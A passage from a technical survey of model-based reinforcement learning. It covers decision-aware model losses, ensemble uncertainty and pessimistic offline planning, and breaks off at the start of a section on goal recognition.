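In Shooter with moving bullseyes, hallucinated replay produced a good policy where ordinary training failed. With stationary bullseyes, which the model can predict perfectly, it did somewhat worse than ordinary training. Hallucinated replay can also become unstable, because each update changes the states the model trains on next. If a target disappears from the model's predicted image, the model learns to make one appear from nowhere, which causes new errors. When Talvitie trained a single model on 15-step rollouts, its planning performance collapsed, even though the model class contained a perfect model. Using a separate model for each step of the rollout, as in the theory, avoids this collapse, and in practice short training rollouts also worked.

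### Rewards in states that cannot occur

A rollout can contain states that never occur in reality, and even a correct reward function may give the wrong reward for them. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives an example from a version of Shooter in which the image shows an explosion whenever a bullet hits a target. The model predicts each pixel from a neighbourhood too small to include the bullet below the target, so it draws a malformed explosion. The game's exact reward function checks for a proper explosion and returns zero because there isn't one, so the planner has no reason to shoot.

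Talvitie's remedy is to train the reward model on the rollouts as well, by pairing each predicted state with the reward that the real system gave at that step. With this change, planning worked about as well as with a perfect model. Self-correcting dynamics alone did not help, because the model still could not draw the explosion. Under the same two conditions as before, the error in value is at most

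$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big|r(s_t, a_t) - \hat r(\hat s_t, a_t)\big| ,$$

which contains no term for errors in the states.

Planners that measure the distance to a goal image may have a similar problem. In Metaworld, this distance separated good plans from bad ones very well with real frames, but hardly at all with predicted features. A cost function trained on predicted features might do better, though it would need retraining whenever the model changes.

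### Giving more weight to relevant data

Distribution correction keeps the likelihood loss but multiplies each transition by a weight:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_{i} w_i \log \hat p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

The natural weight is $d^\pi(s_i,a_i)/\nu(s_i,a_i)$, the ratio whose largest value is the coverage coefficient. With this weight, the loss measures error under the policy's own occupancy, as the simulation lemma requires. The ratio is unknown, so these methods estimate it, for instance with a classifier. Other methods give more weight to transitions from trajectories with high reward, or to transitions that most affect the policy's gradient. Wei and colleagues report that one method that estimates the ratio learned faster than MBPO on simulated robots and reached higher rewards.

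Weights matter most when the model is too simple to fit the dynamics everywhere, because they determine where it will be wrong. If the model class contains the true dynamics and data are unlimited, all positive weights lead to the same model. With limited data, putting large weights on a small region makes the fit depend on few examples. If the region supplies 0.1% of 10,000 transitions, the fit relies on ten. No weight can help where there are no data, as with the large actions the planner chose in the scalar example.

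### Predicting values instead of states

In the simulation lemma, a prediction error matters only through the expected value of the next state. Farahmand and colleagues turned this into a loss in 2017, called value-aware model learning:

$$L_{\text{VAML}}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\; \max_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \Big| \sum_{s'} \big(p(s'\mid s,a) - \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\, V(s') \Big|^2 .$$

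The maximum runs over a set $\mathcal V$ of possible value functions, because the true one is unknown. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function up to a certain steepness, the loss amounts to a Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true outcomes. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the distance between states then determines how much each error counts. With the ordinary distance, the loss reflects nothing about the task except the smoothness of its value function, so it is again a general measure of prediction error. To make the loss specific to a task, the designer has to choose a smaller set of functions or a distance that reflects value.

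A 2018 variant avoids the maximum by using the agent's current value estimate $\hat V$. For each recorded transition, it compares the average of $\hat V$ over the model's predictions with $\hat V(s'_i)$. Early in training $\hat V$ is poor, and it is least reliable at predicted states far from the data, which this loss does nothing to discourage. Voelcker and colleagues responded in 2022 by approximating $\hat V$ with a straight line around the recorded next state. For a deterministic model with $n$ state variables, the squared value error is then at most

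$$n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\partial \hat V}{\partial s_j}\Big|_{s'_i}\right)^{2} \big(\hat s'_{i,j} - s'_{i,j}\big)^2 .$$

This is a squared error that weights each variable according to its effect on value. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) points out that the same weights can be applied to each step of a multi-step loss.

A linear approximation of the value function can miss an abrupt change in value. In the cliff example, the robot's true next position is just over the edge, but the model predicts one just inside it. If value is flat on both sides of the edge, its gradient at the true position is zero, so the worst error in the example adds nothing to the loss.

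### A wrong model with the right values

Suppose a robot can go left or right, and then presses one of two buttons in the room it reaches:

| Room | Reward for button 1 | Reward for button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 20 |
| Blue | 10 | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 15 |

Left leads to the red room and right to the green one, but the model predicts that left leads to the blue room. Its log-likelihood loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to left leading to the red room. But for a robot that always presses button 1, red and blue are both worth 10, so the model assigns the right value to both directions.

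Now suppose the robot learns to press the better button in each room. The model predicts 10 for going left and 15 for going right, so the robot goes right, although left would earn 20. If training continues with the new value function, it can correct this error, because red is now worth 20 and blue 10. A later change of reward causes more trouble. Suppose the robot still presses only button 1, and someone sets that button's reward to zero in the blue room. The robot never enters the blue room, so the change shouldn't matter, but the model now predicts zero for going left, and the robot goes to the green room and earns only 4. A model trained by likelihood would have predicted the red room and needed no correction in either case.

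Value equivalence makes the choice of policies and functions explicit. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if, for every policy and function in those sets, it gives the same result as the real system for one step of reward plus the discounted $v$ of the next state. Larger sets admit fewer models, until only the true one is left. If the only function is the value of always pressing button 1, the wrong model above is value equivalent for any set of policies. If the functions also include the value of always pressing button 2, the model is not value equivalent for any set containing a policy that goes left, because red is worth 20 and blue 0 under the added function. Matching the values of all deterministic policies is enough for optimal planning.

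Learned models never match exactly. In 2022, Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, allowed an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in the result over $k$ steps. If the functions are estimates of all policies' value functions, each correct to within $\varepsilon_V$, the value lost by planning with the model is at most

$$\frac{2\,(\varepsilon + 2\gamma^k \varepsilon_V)}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

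With $\gamma = 0.99$, $k = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 20 if the value estimates are perfect and about 60 if they are also off by 0.1. An error in the estimated values adds almost twice as much to the bound as an equal error in the model. Choosing $k = 100$ shrinks the factor in front but may not shrink the bound, because $\varepsilon$ now covers a hundred steps. If the one-step errors add up in the worst way, the bound is 20 again.

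A small model can give better plans when it matches a few functions well than when it matches many badly. Grimm and colleagues found this for some of the simplest models they trained on a grid world with four rooms. They limited the rank of the models' transition matrices and varied the number of random functions that the models had to match from 1 to 19.

### Predicting rewards along a sequence of actions

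MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2020 that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a latent model trained to predict rewards and values. It never has to reconstruct the board or the screen. Jiang examines a simplified version of its loss. From each recorded state $s_t$, the model replays the recorded actions and tries to predict the rewards that followed:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \sum_{j=t}^{H} \big(r_j - r(\hat s_j, a_j)\big)^2, \qquad \hat s_t = s_t,\; \hat s_{j+1} \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid \hat s_j, a_j).$$

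This removes the need to decide which errors in a state matter. Jiang constructs two cases in which it fails.

In the first example, the system moves at random to state A or state C, whatever the agent does. The action "left" earns 1 in A and 0 in C, and "right" earns 0 in A and 1 in C. Both actions would earn ½ in a third state, B, but the system never goes there. The data come from an agent that acts at random. When the true model replays a recorded action, it samples A or C independently of the state the system actually reached. Half the time it is in the wrong state and its squared error is 1, so its expected loss is ½. A wrong model that always predicts B is off by ½ every time, so its loss is ¼. Minimising this loss would therefore select the wrong model, even with unlimited data. That model predicts a reward of ½ for the best policy, which goes left in A and right in C and actually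 earns 1.

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) explain why the whole family of value-aware losses favours models with too little randomness. When the model's predictions are random samples, the expected loss includes their variance, so training rewards reducing it. An engineer can estimate this variance from several samples and subtract it from the loss. In Jiang's example, this correction lowers the true model's loss to ¼, which only ties it with the other model, because both predict an average reward of ½ for either action. To tell them apart, the loss has to use the value of a policy that reacts to the state. Under the best policy, A and C are worth 1 and B is worth ½.

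MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and subtracting the variance does not correct the errors this causes in the values. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0. Even a perfect model will often sample one state while the real system reaches the other, so the loss pulls both values towards 5. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough for one-step predictions of value, since it can predict a single state whose value equals the average over the possible next states. This helps explain why MuZero and its successors succeed with deterministic models, though stochastic models still did better in some of the experiments.

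Jiang's second case is deterministic. An agent chooses "left" or "right" at each of $H$ steps, and only the last action affects the true reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The true system has a single state at each step, while the wrong model's state records every action so far. The wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that going right every time earns 100. Data from random actions reveal the mistake only if they contain that one sequence, which has a probability of $2^{-H}$. For 20 steps, that is about one trajectory in a million. A planner that searches all the sequences in the wrong model would choose that one.

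The data meet the usual standard for coverage, because no policy visits any state-action pair more than twice as often as the data do. Likelihood training would reveal the wrong model's error after the first "right", since the model predicts a different next state from the one recorded. The reward loss doesn't use the recorded next state, so it can reveal the error only after the whole sequence. Jiang's examples are worst cases, and he cites a 2023 result that the loss may be justified for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

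### One objective for the model and the policy

The losses so far train the model and leave the policy to a separate step. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train both on the same objective, a lower bound on the real reward. The policy acts in the learned model, but with a modified reward:

$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r(s,a) + \log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat p(s'\mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma).$$

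For positive rewards, any model and any policy $\pi$,

$$\log J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The proof rewrites the true average reward as a weighted average over the model's rollouts, then uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The middle term of $\tilde r$ penalises transitions to which the model assigns too high a probability. This discourages the policy from visiting places where the model is wrong.

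The model that maximises the bound overestimates the probability of good outcomes. Suppose a policy earns 30 or 10 with equal probability, so its average is 20. The best model gives the higher outcome a probability of ¾. It therefore predicts an average of 25, but the penalty corrects for this, and the bound is exactly $\log 20$. With the true probabilities, the bound would be only $\log 17.3$. This equality holds for the bound over whole trajectories; the step-by-step version above is generally looser. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that such optimism helps exploration. In a grid world with random slips, their method learned faster than ordinary Q-learning on the correct model.

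Because $p$ is unknown, the method trains a classifier to tell real transitions from predicted ones and calculates the ratio from the classifier's output. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. On larger tasks, the penalty kept the policy away from unfamiliar states it needed to explore. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of the policy's reward, so their main experiments do not optimise the bound.

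This simplified method performed about as well as MBPO on three walking and running tasks. It did better than MBPO on all four tasks of a robot-manipulation benchmark, and better than a model-free method on two of them. Eysenbach and colleagues think this is probably because training against a classifier gave a more accurate model of contact. If so, the gain came from better prediction rather than from a shared objective. They also tried value-aware learning and a value-weighted likelihood loss on one of the manipulation tasks, and both did poorly.

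Differentiable planning links the two parts even more directly. In one version, Nikishin and colleagues compute the optimal action values $Q_\theta$ in the model and adjust the model until these values fit the real data:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big(r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s'_i,a') - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2 .$$

Their method uses a smooth approximation to the maximum. Each update needs the derivative of a planning problem's solution, which takes a lot of computation and is usually approximated. Talvitie objects to training only for control performance because the model then learns nothing from new data that don't yet help improve the policy, as can happen when the agent has seen little reward.

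### Comparison with plain likelihood

Wei and colleagues' survey includes several direct comparisons with likelihood training. "Policy-gradient matching" in the table is a related loss that compares the policy's gradient in the model with its gradient in the real system.

| Loss | Test | Result against likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Value-aware | Small finite problem, coarse model | Better |
| Value equivalence | Two grid-like tasks and cartpole, model of limited rank | Better |
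| Value-gradient weights | Two simulated robots, large network | About the same |
| Value-gradient weights | Small network, or irrelevant state variables added | Better |
| Policy-gradient matching | Linear system, quadratic cost | Worse |
| Policy-gradient matching | The same with irrelevant variables | Better |
| Policy-gradient matching | Simulated robots, with or without irrelevant variables | About the same |
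| Differentiable planning | Cartpole and one simulated robot, small network or irrelevant variables | Better |

Decision-aware losses helped mainly when the model could not represent the whole system, or when much of the state was irrelevant to the task. The theory would suggest this, since a model that can fit the whole system does not have to trade accuracy in one part for accuracy in another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes a stronger claim to value-aware researchers, that the advantage of their methods grows with the dimension of the observations. The tests with irrelevant variables support this claim to some extent. However, latent world models already remove some irrelevant detail before they predict, so a decision-aware loss should help them less.

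It is still unclear whether the advantage holds in large models. The best-known evidence for it comes from TD-MPC2, which outperformed DreamerV3 on 104 continuous control tasks. When a single TD-MPC2 agent was trained on 80 tasks, larger models earned much higher rewards. But TD-MPC2 trains its model to predict future latent states as well as rewards and values, and it plans at run time, while DreamerV3 acts with a trained policy. The comparison therefore cannot show which part of the loss, if any, made the difference.

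General-purpose prediction also has advantages that a test on a single task does not measure. DINO-WM receives its goals as images after training, so no value function is available while the model is learning. A model can learn to predict the next state from every recorded transition, even if the agent has never found a reward. An engineer can also check a predicted state against a recording and correct it, whereas Wei and colleagues warn that correcting a value-equivalent model in only some states may introduce errors into values that were right.

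Training on many tasks reduces the conflict between predicting values and predicting states, because a model that has to give correct values for many rewards and policies has fewer ways to be wrong about the states. For a fixed task and a small model, a decision-aware loss is worth trying. If the goals will change, the evidence favours training the model primarily to predict states or features, with reward and value losses added.

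## Estimating where the model is unreliable and planning around it

Changing the loss can move a model's errors to places where they do less harm, but some errors remain. A planner could avoid them given an estimate of where they occur. Most methods get this estimate by training several models, called an ensemble, on the same task and treating predictions as unreliable where the models disagree.

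### Randomness and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the system is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has seen too little data (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. A planner needs to tell the two apart because an action with random outcomes may still be a good choice if their probabilities are well estimated, but the predicted probabilities for an unfamiliar action may be wrong.

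A single probabilistic network estimates only the noise. Chua and colleagues therefore train five. Each network gets its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the recorded transitions, so it sees some transitions several times and misses about a third of them. Where data are plentiful, the networks learn nearly the same thing. Where data are scarce, they tend to fill the gap differently. If member $m$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the variance of the combined prediction is

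$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{randomness}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. Suppose three networks predict how far a push will move a box, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If all three means are 10 cm, the variance is 4, all of it noise. If the means are 4, 10 and 16 cm, the noise is still 4, but disagreement adds 24.

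### Trajectory sampling

Chua and colleagues' planner, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), carries both kinds of uncertainty along a rollout. It scores each candidate action sequence as follows:

1. Make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each to one of the five networks.
2. For each particle, draw the next state at random from the Gaussian that its network predicts.
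3. Repeat to the end of the horizon, always with the candidate's actions.
4. Add up the rewards along each particle's path and average the 20 totals.

CEM uses these averages to choose among candidates, and the agent replans after every action.

A particle can keep its network for the whole rollout or switch to a random one at every step. Suppose the networks disagree about a constant drift, with a standard deviation of 1 mm per step. After 25 steps, the positions of particles that keep their networks have a standard deviation of 25 mm. With switching, the differences partly cancel and the standard deviation is 5 mm. Keeping the network fits the problem better because the true dynamics are unknown but do not change from step to step. It also lets the planner separate the two uncertainties at any point in the rollout by comparing the spread within each network's particles with the spread between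 the networks' averages.

PETS does not penalise disagreement among its networks. If a plan's predicted return is 10 under four networks and, wrongly, 100 under the fifth, its score is the average, 28, and it beats a plan with a predicted return of 20 under all five. Averaging reduces the effect of one network's error but does not remove it, and it does not reduce an error that all the networks share.

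Probabilistic ensembles did best on three of Chua and colleagues' four tasks, and on Half-cheetah PETS needed about an eighth as much data as SAC. Single probabilistic networks generally did better than ensembles of deterministic ones, so representing uncertainty from limited data cannot explain the whole gain. How the planner propagated uncertainty made only a small difference.

### A penalty that gives a lower bound

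Overrated plans do the most damage in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot run its policy, discover the mistake and retrain. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the predicted value of plans that rely on uncertain predictions.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an error estimate from the reward. Their argument uses the simulation lemma in the form that averages over $\hat d^\pi$, the occupancy of the policy in the model. With $V$ for the policy's true value function, the lemma gives

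$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d^\pi}\Big[r(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p(s'\mid s,a) - p(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big].$$

Suppose that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's total-variation error at every state and action. If all values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the sum is at most $V_{\max}\,u(s,a)$. Therefore

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}\big[r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)\big], \qquad \lambda = \gamma V_{\max}.$$

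The penalised value $\tilde J$ is a lower bound on the true value of every policy at once, so it still holds for the policy that the search selects. If $\tilde\pi$ has the highest penalised value, then for any other policy $\pi$

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge \tilde J(\tilde\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - \frac{2\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}[u(s,a)] .$$

Here the error estimate has to be small only along the good plan $\pi$, whereas the earlier planning bound required the model to be accurate under both the best plan and the chosen one. The estimate is small along the policy that collected the data, so the resulting plan should not be much worse than that policy.

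Suppose a robot has to choose between a familiar corridor and a shortcut that appears in few recordings. One transition decides the outcome, which is worth between 0 and 100, so the penalty is $100u$ without discounting. The model predicts that both routes are always open, but the corridor is blocked 1% of the time and the shortcut 30% of the time. A blocked route is worth 0.

| | Corridor | Shortcut |
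|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 70 | 90 |
| Error estimate $u$ | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Penalised value | 68 | 50 |
| True value | 69.3 | 63 |

The penalty makes the robot take the corridor, which is better than the shortcut it would otherwise choose. But if the shortcut were always open, the robot would score about 20 points less because of the penalty. If every member of the ensemble had missed the obstruction, $u$ would be only 0.10 and the shortcut's penalised value would be 80. The robot would then take the shortcut, and the penalised value, which is supposed to be a lower bound, would be 17 points above the true value.

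Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard boundary instead. They call a state-action pair "known" if they can guarantee that the model's total-variation error there is at most $\alpha$. Any other pair sends the simulated agent to an absorbing state, where it receives the worst possible reward forever. Apart from errors that shrink with more data or a better search, the value lost is at most

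$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the time at which the best policy first enters unknown territory in the real system. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the most any policy can lose is 200. The bound is 181 if the best policy leaves the known region after 10 steps, 73 after 100 and about 1 after 500. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, which MOReL's boundary forbids.

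### Penalties in practice

Both guarantees require a valid error estimate, and neural networks do not provide one. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. This mainly measures noise rather than disagreement between members. The theoretical $\lambda$ is also too large to be practical. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, it equals 99, so misplacing 1% of the probability would cancel nearly all of the maximum reward for a step. Engineers therefore choose $\lambda$ by trial and error.

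MOPO scored higher than MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100. On the remaining dataset, which mixed expert and mediocre runs of Hopper, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24, while imitating the recorded actions scored 112. The penalty helped most clearly when the task differed from the one in the recordings. Yu and colleagues trained on data from a four-legged robot running straight ahead, but rewarded running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO achieved a return of 2,531, compared with 14 for MBPO and 2,312 for the best recorded trajectory.

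In 2025, this approach produced a walking policy for a real robot. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, used a recurrent network with five output heads for the ANYmal D robot and penalised the variance of their predictions. In tests with different penalties, the choice of $\lambda$ decided whether the robot could walk at all:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Behaviour under the true dynamics |
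|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Collisions and failure to walk, despite high predicted rewards |
| 1.0 | Effective walking |
| 2.0 or more | Standing still or making small, useless movements |

The useful range is narrow, and a designer who can't test policies on the real system has no obvious way to find it. Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of walking, or 180,000 transitions, under an existing controller for their hardware demonstration. The learned policy ran on the robot, but they report no success rate or comparison on hardware, so the demonstration does not show how much the penalty contributed. They found that the penalty alone did not make learning from these recordings fully stable, partly because the data lacked contact labels, and that adding simulated data with those labels helped.

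### When the members agree and are wrong

Members of an ensemble usually share an architecture and a source of data, so they can make the same mistakes. Their disagreement measures how differently they fill gaps in the data, but the lower bound is guaranteed only if the estimated error is never smaller than the true error. Calibration tests, which compare estimated with actual error, show that in latent world models the estimates can fail even to rank predictions by their actual error.

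Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied the recurrent latent model used in the Dreamer systems. When an ensemble that predicts joint positions and velocities starts from an unfamiliar state, its rollouts tend to become unstable and its members increasingly disagree, which warns that the predictions are unreliable. The latent model's rollouts instead drifted back towards familiar regions, where disagreement fell even though the same actions took the real system elsewhere. If the familiar region had high rewards, the model also predicted too much reward. A penalty on disagreement would do little against this error, because disagreement is low in the predicted states.

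How well disagreement predicts error also depends on the actions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and feature error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when they were random. Early CEM candidates are also random, so the correlation during planning may be closer to 0.03.

Error in latent features doesn't directly measure physical error. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three predictors for DINO-WM on Push-T, along with a separate network that reads the block's position from the latent features, so they could measure errors in pixels. The predictors' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's position one step ahead, but only 0.22 by 15 steps. Disagreement kept growing, unlike in Berger and colleagues' rollouts, but counting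 steps ranked the errors just as well when predictions from all steps were pooled. This weakens one piece of evidence from ANYmal, where Li and colleagues show disagreement and error rising together along a rollout. If both grow with time, they will rise together even if disagreement doesn't distinguish a good plan from a bad one of the same length.

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulator during an episode and gave the predictors the latest three real frames. On a slippery floor, the physical error rose to 2.8 times its normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal episodes went off in 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

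The predictors failed to react because they did not use the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, the error hardly changed, even on the slippery floor. In the training data, the block moved only while the agent pushed it, and friction never varied, so using the block's motion would have improved predictions little. A more varied ensemble would probably not help, since its members would not use the motion either. Khan and Šiljak's ensemble members received only about 5% as much training as the original model, but the released DINO-WM model also did not use the motion.

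The difference between the predicted frame and the observed one is a more reliable signal, and it doubled on the slippery floor. A robot can use it to decide when to slow down or stop relying on its model. But it is available only after the robot has acted, so it can't be used to rank plans the robot hasn't tried. The scores for unfamiliar predicted states can't reliably rank those plans either, as the adversarial plans on Wall and Cube showed.

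### Failures that remain with perfect dynamics

Penalties can also work for a reason unrelated to model error. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model in methods that use these penalties with the true simulator. This removed all model error, so every uncertainty penalty became zero. Performance often collapsed, although removing the error should have improved it. The table gives scores for the penalty method MOBILE and for RAVL, a remedy explained below, on the "medium" datasets, which were recorded with partly trained policies.

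| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets, by 22% and 31% on two others, and hardly changed on the last two.

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts from recorded states, which these methods take over from MBPO. The value estimate $Q(s,a)$ learns from each imagined transition by the update

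$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')) .$$

Some states are so far from the data that the agent can reach them only on the last step of a rollout. Updates to earlier states use the estimated values of these edge states, but no rollout continues from them, so no update ever corrects those values. If one is too high by chance, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to the states before it. In a simple two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics, Sims and colleagues prevented the collapse just by inserting the correct values at the edge states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled.

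Their remedy, RAVL, trains an ensemble of value estimates and uses the lowest one in each update. The estimates disagree most at the edge states, so using the lowest one reduces the value assigned to those states. Uncertainty penalties on the model tend to be high in the same places, which would explain why the penalties also help.

The experiment removes the model's errors and the penalty together, so it shows that the penalty does more than guard against model errors, but not that those errors are harmless. Sims and colleagues note that learned models on this benchmark are highly accurate, and that model errors and wrong values at the end of rollouts may occur together elsewhere. ANYmal is probably such a case, because policies trained there with a weak penalty earned high rewards inside the model and then failed under the true dynamics. A wrong value at the end of a rollout can mislead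 a policy, but it can't make the model mispredict the policy's rewards. CEM's adversarial plans on Wall don't involve a learned value estimate, so wrong values can't explain them either.

### Averaging over plausible models instead of fearing the worst

Pessimism can make an agent miss better options even when the error estimates are good. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. In the dataset, the first machine pays out half the time and the second is never played. A large enough penalty for uncertainty makes the agent play the first machine forever. Suppose another agent has 100 plays, tries the second machine for the first ten, and then settles on the better one. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, this agent wins about 90 times instead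 of 50. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times, only four fewer than if it had always played the first machine.

A Bayesian agent makes this trade-off by maximising its average value over all models that fit the data, weighted by their probability:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid \text{data})}\big[J(\pi, m)\big].$$

The policy has to remember what has happened so far, because each outcome is evidence about which model is right. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, approximates the distribution over models with an ensemble of 100 networks and uses one network throughout each rollout, like the particles in PETS that never switch networks. It ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, but it does not penalise disagreement.

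The resulting rollouts are long. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Long rollouts reduce the problem that Sims and colleagues found, because discounting shrinks the weight of the value estimate at the end of the rollout. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement threshold for ending rollouts from the maximum to the 99th percentile, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80 to 45. At the 90th percentile, it fell to 23. The estimated values in the failed runs were far too high.

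On average, though, NEUBAY does not beat the best pessimistic methods:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best model-based competitor |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, navigation | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. Which approach works better depends on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with mediocre behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On Hopper's medium dataset, adding a penalty to it raised its score from 54 to 106.

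## Recognising an agent's goal with a learned model

A transition model and a planner can also help an observer work out what another agent is trying to do. Goal recognition means inferring which of several candidate goals an observed agent is pursuing, for example which of five parking bays a driver is heading for. It is planning in reverse. The observer computes how the agent would behave if it wanted each goal, and checks which of these plans best fits the agent's actual behaviour. (Inferring a whole reward function is a more general version of the problem.)

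Bayes' rule turns the fit into a probability. If $P(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before the observer has seen anything, and $P(O \mid g)$ is the likelihood of the observations $O$ for an agent with that goal, then

$$P(g \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(O \mid g')\,P(g')} .$$

The likelihood is the difficult part. Most methods assume that agents prefer efficient plans, so a goal becomes less likely if the observed states lie far from any efficient route to it.

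### Mirroring and cost differences

In *Online Probabilistic Goal Recognition over Nominal Models* (2019), Pereira, Vered and colleagues adapted two established methods to neural transition models. A nominal model is an approximation that an engineer uses in place of the true dynamics.

Their first method, mirroring, compares the states along two plans for each goal:

1. Before watching the agent, plan from its starting state to each candidate goal. These are the ideal plans.
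2. When a new observation arrives, plan from the previous observed state to the new one, and add this piece to the path so far.
3. For each goal, plan from the newest observed state to the goal and join the result to the path. This is the observation plan for that goal.
4. Add up the squared distances between the states of the two plans to get a matching error $\epsilon_g$.
5. Set the likelihood to $1/(1+\epsilon_g)$ and apply Bayes' rule. Return to step 2 when the next observation arrives.

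If the two plans are identical, the likelihood is 1. A matching error of 0.5 gives a likelihood of 0.67.

The second method goes back to Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner, who in 2010 compared the cheapest plan that includes the observed behaviour with the cheapest plan that avoids at least part of it. Their models were symbolic, with a written list of conditions and effects for every action, so they could edit the list to force or forbid the observed behaviour. A neural network has no such list. Pereira and colleagues therefore change the cost function instead:

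1. For each goal, find a plan under a cost that penalises states far from the observations.
2. Find another plan under a cost that rewards states far from the observations.
3. Compute the ordinary cost of both plans, without the penalty or the reward. Call these costs $C_g^{+}$ and $C_g^{-}$.
4. Set the likelihood to $1/\big(1+\exp(-\beta\,(C_g^{-}-C_g^{+}))\big)$ and apply Bayes' rule.

The likelihood is close to 1 if avoiding the observed states would have cost the agent much more than visiting them. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference in cost affects the likelihood. With five goals and ten observations, mirroring calls the planner 65 times and the cost-difference method calls it 100 times.

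### How model error shifts the odds

Suppose an agent walks along a wall towards a door. Goal A is in the next room, and goal B is in a corner of the agent's own room. The learned model includes a gap in the wall that doesn't exist, which makes the route to A look shorter. The model also underestimates the distance back from the door to B.

| | Cheapest route | Cheapest route through the observed states | Extra cost |
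|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, true dynamics | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Goal B, true dynamics | 5 | 7 | 2 |
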